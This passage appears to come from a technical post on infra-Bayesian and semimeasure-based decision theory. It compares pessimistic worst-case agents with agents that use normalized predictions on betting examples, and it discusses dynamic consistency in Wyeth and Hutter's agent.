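Kosoy's argument doesn't carry over directly to the core of a semimeasure. Her sets can give predictions for the even bits forever while leaving the odd bits unconstrained. A program that stops at an odd bit it can't predict also makes no predictions for the later even bits, so under the core everything after that point is equally unknown.

On the 2011 sequence of repeated bits, a pessimist keeps refusing a bet that would always win. The conditional loss at some repeated bits stays above a fixed δ forever, and the pessimist counts all of it against whatever bet it is considering. If δ is 0.1, a bet on the repeated bit that wins 0.1 and risks 1 has a worst-case value of at most 0.9 · 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.01 at those bits. An agent with normalized predictions eventually accepts the bet every time. Infra-Bayesianism is meant for sequences like this one, with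 a learnable part and an incomputable part, but the core with a worst-case rule does worse on it than normalization.

Kosoy says that a pessimistic agent that updates each distribution separately may also later reject its own plan, because plain convex sets of distributions have no *dynamically consistent* update rule. Infra-Bayesianism therefore uses more general objects. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a finite version in which each object combines a probabilistic part with an added offset.

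Wyeth and Hutter's agent avoids this problem. A policy that maximizes its value at the start stays optimal later, except with probability 0. Oddly, though, the agent can value a plan using an outcome that the plan rules out. Suppose it receives the symbols from programs A, B and C as percepts and can bet on the fourth symbol after seeing 000. Its utility is 1.4 if it bets and a 0 comes, 0 if it bets and a 1 comes, and 1 in all other cases. The worst continuation of 00 is one where the agent bets and loses, so B's probability of ¼ adds nothing to a plan's value, even if the plan is to refuse the bet. The plan to bet is worth ½ · 1.4 + ¼ · 1 = 0.95, and the plan to refuse is worth ½ + ¼ = 0.75. Seeing 000 rules out B, and betting is still better, by 1.4 to 1.

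An agent that refuses can't lose the bet. If B's quarter could go only to continuations that fit the agent's own policy, refusing would be worth 1, and the agent would plan to refuse but change its mind after 000 and bet. The core keeps the agent's plans consistent by including futures in which the agent doesn't follow them. For sums of rewards, including these futures makes no difference, because the worst continuation gives the lowest reward at every step whatever the agent does. For utilities that depend on the agent's actions, the missing probability can stand for the agent's own mistakes as well as for what the world might do.
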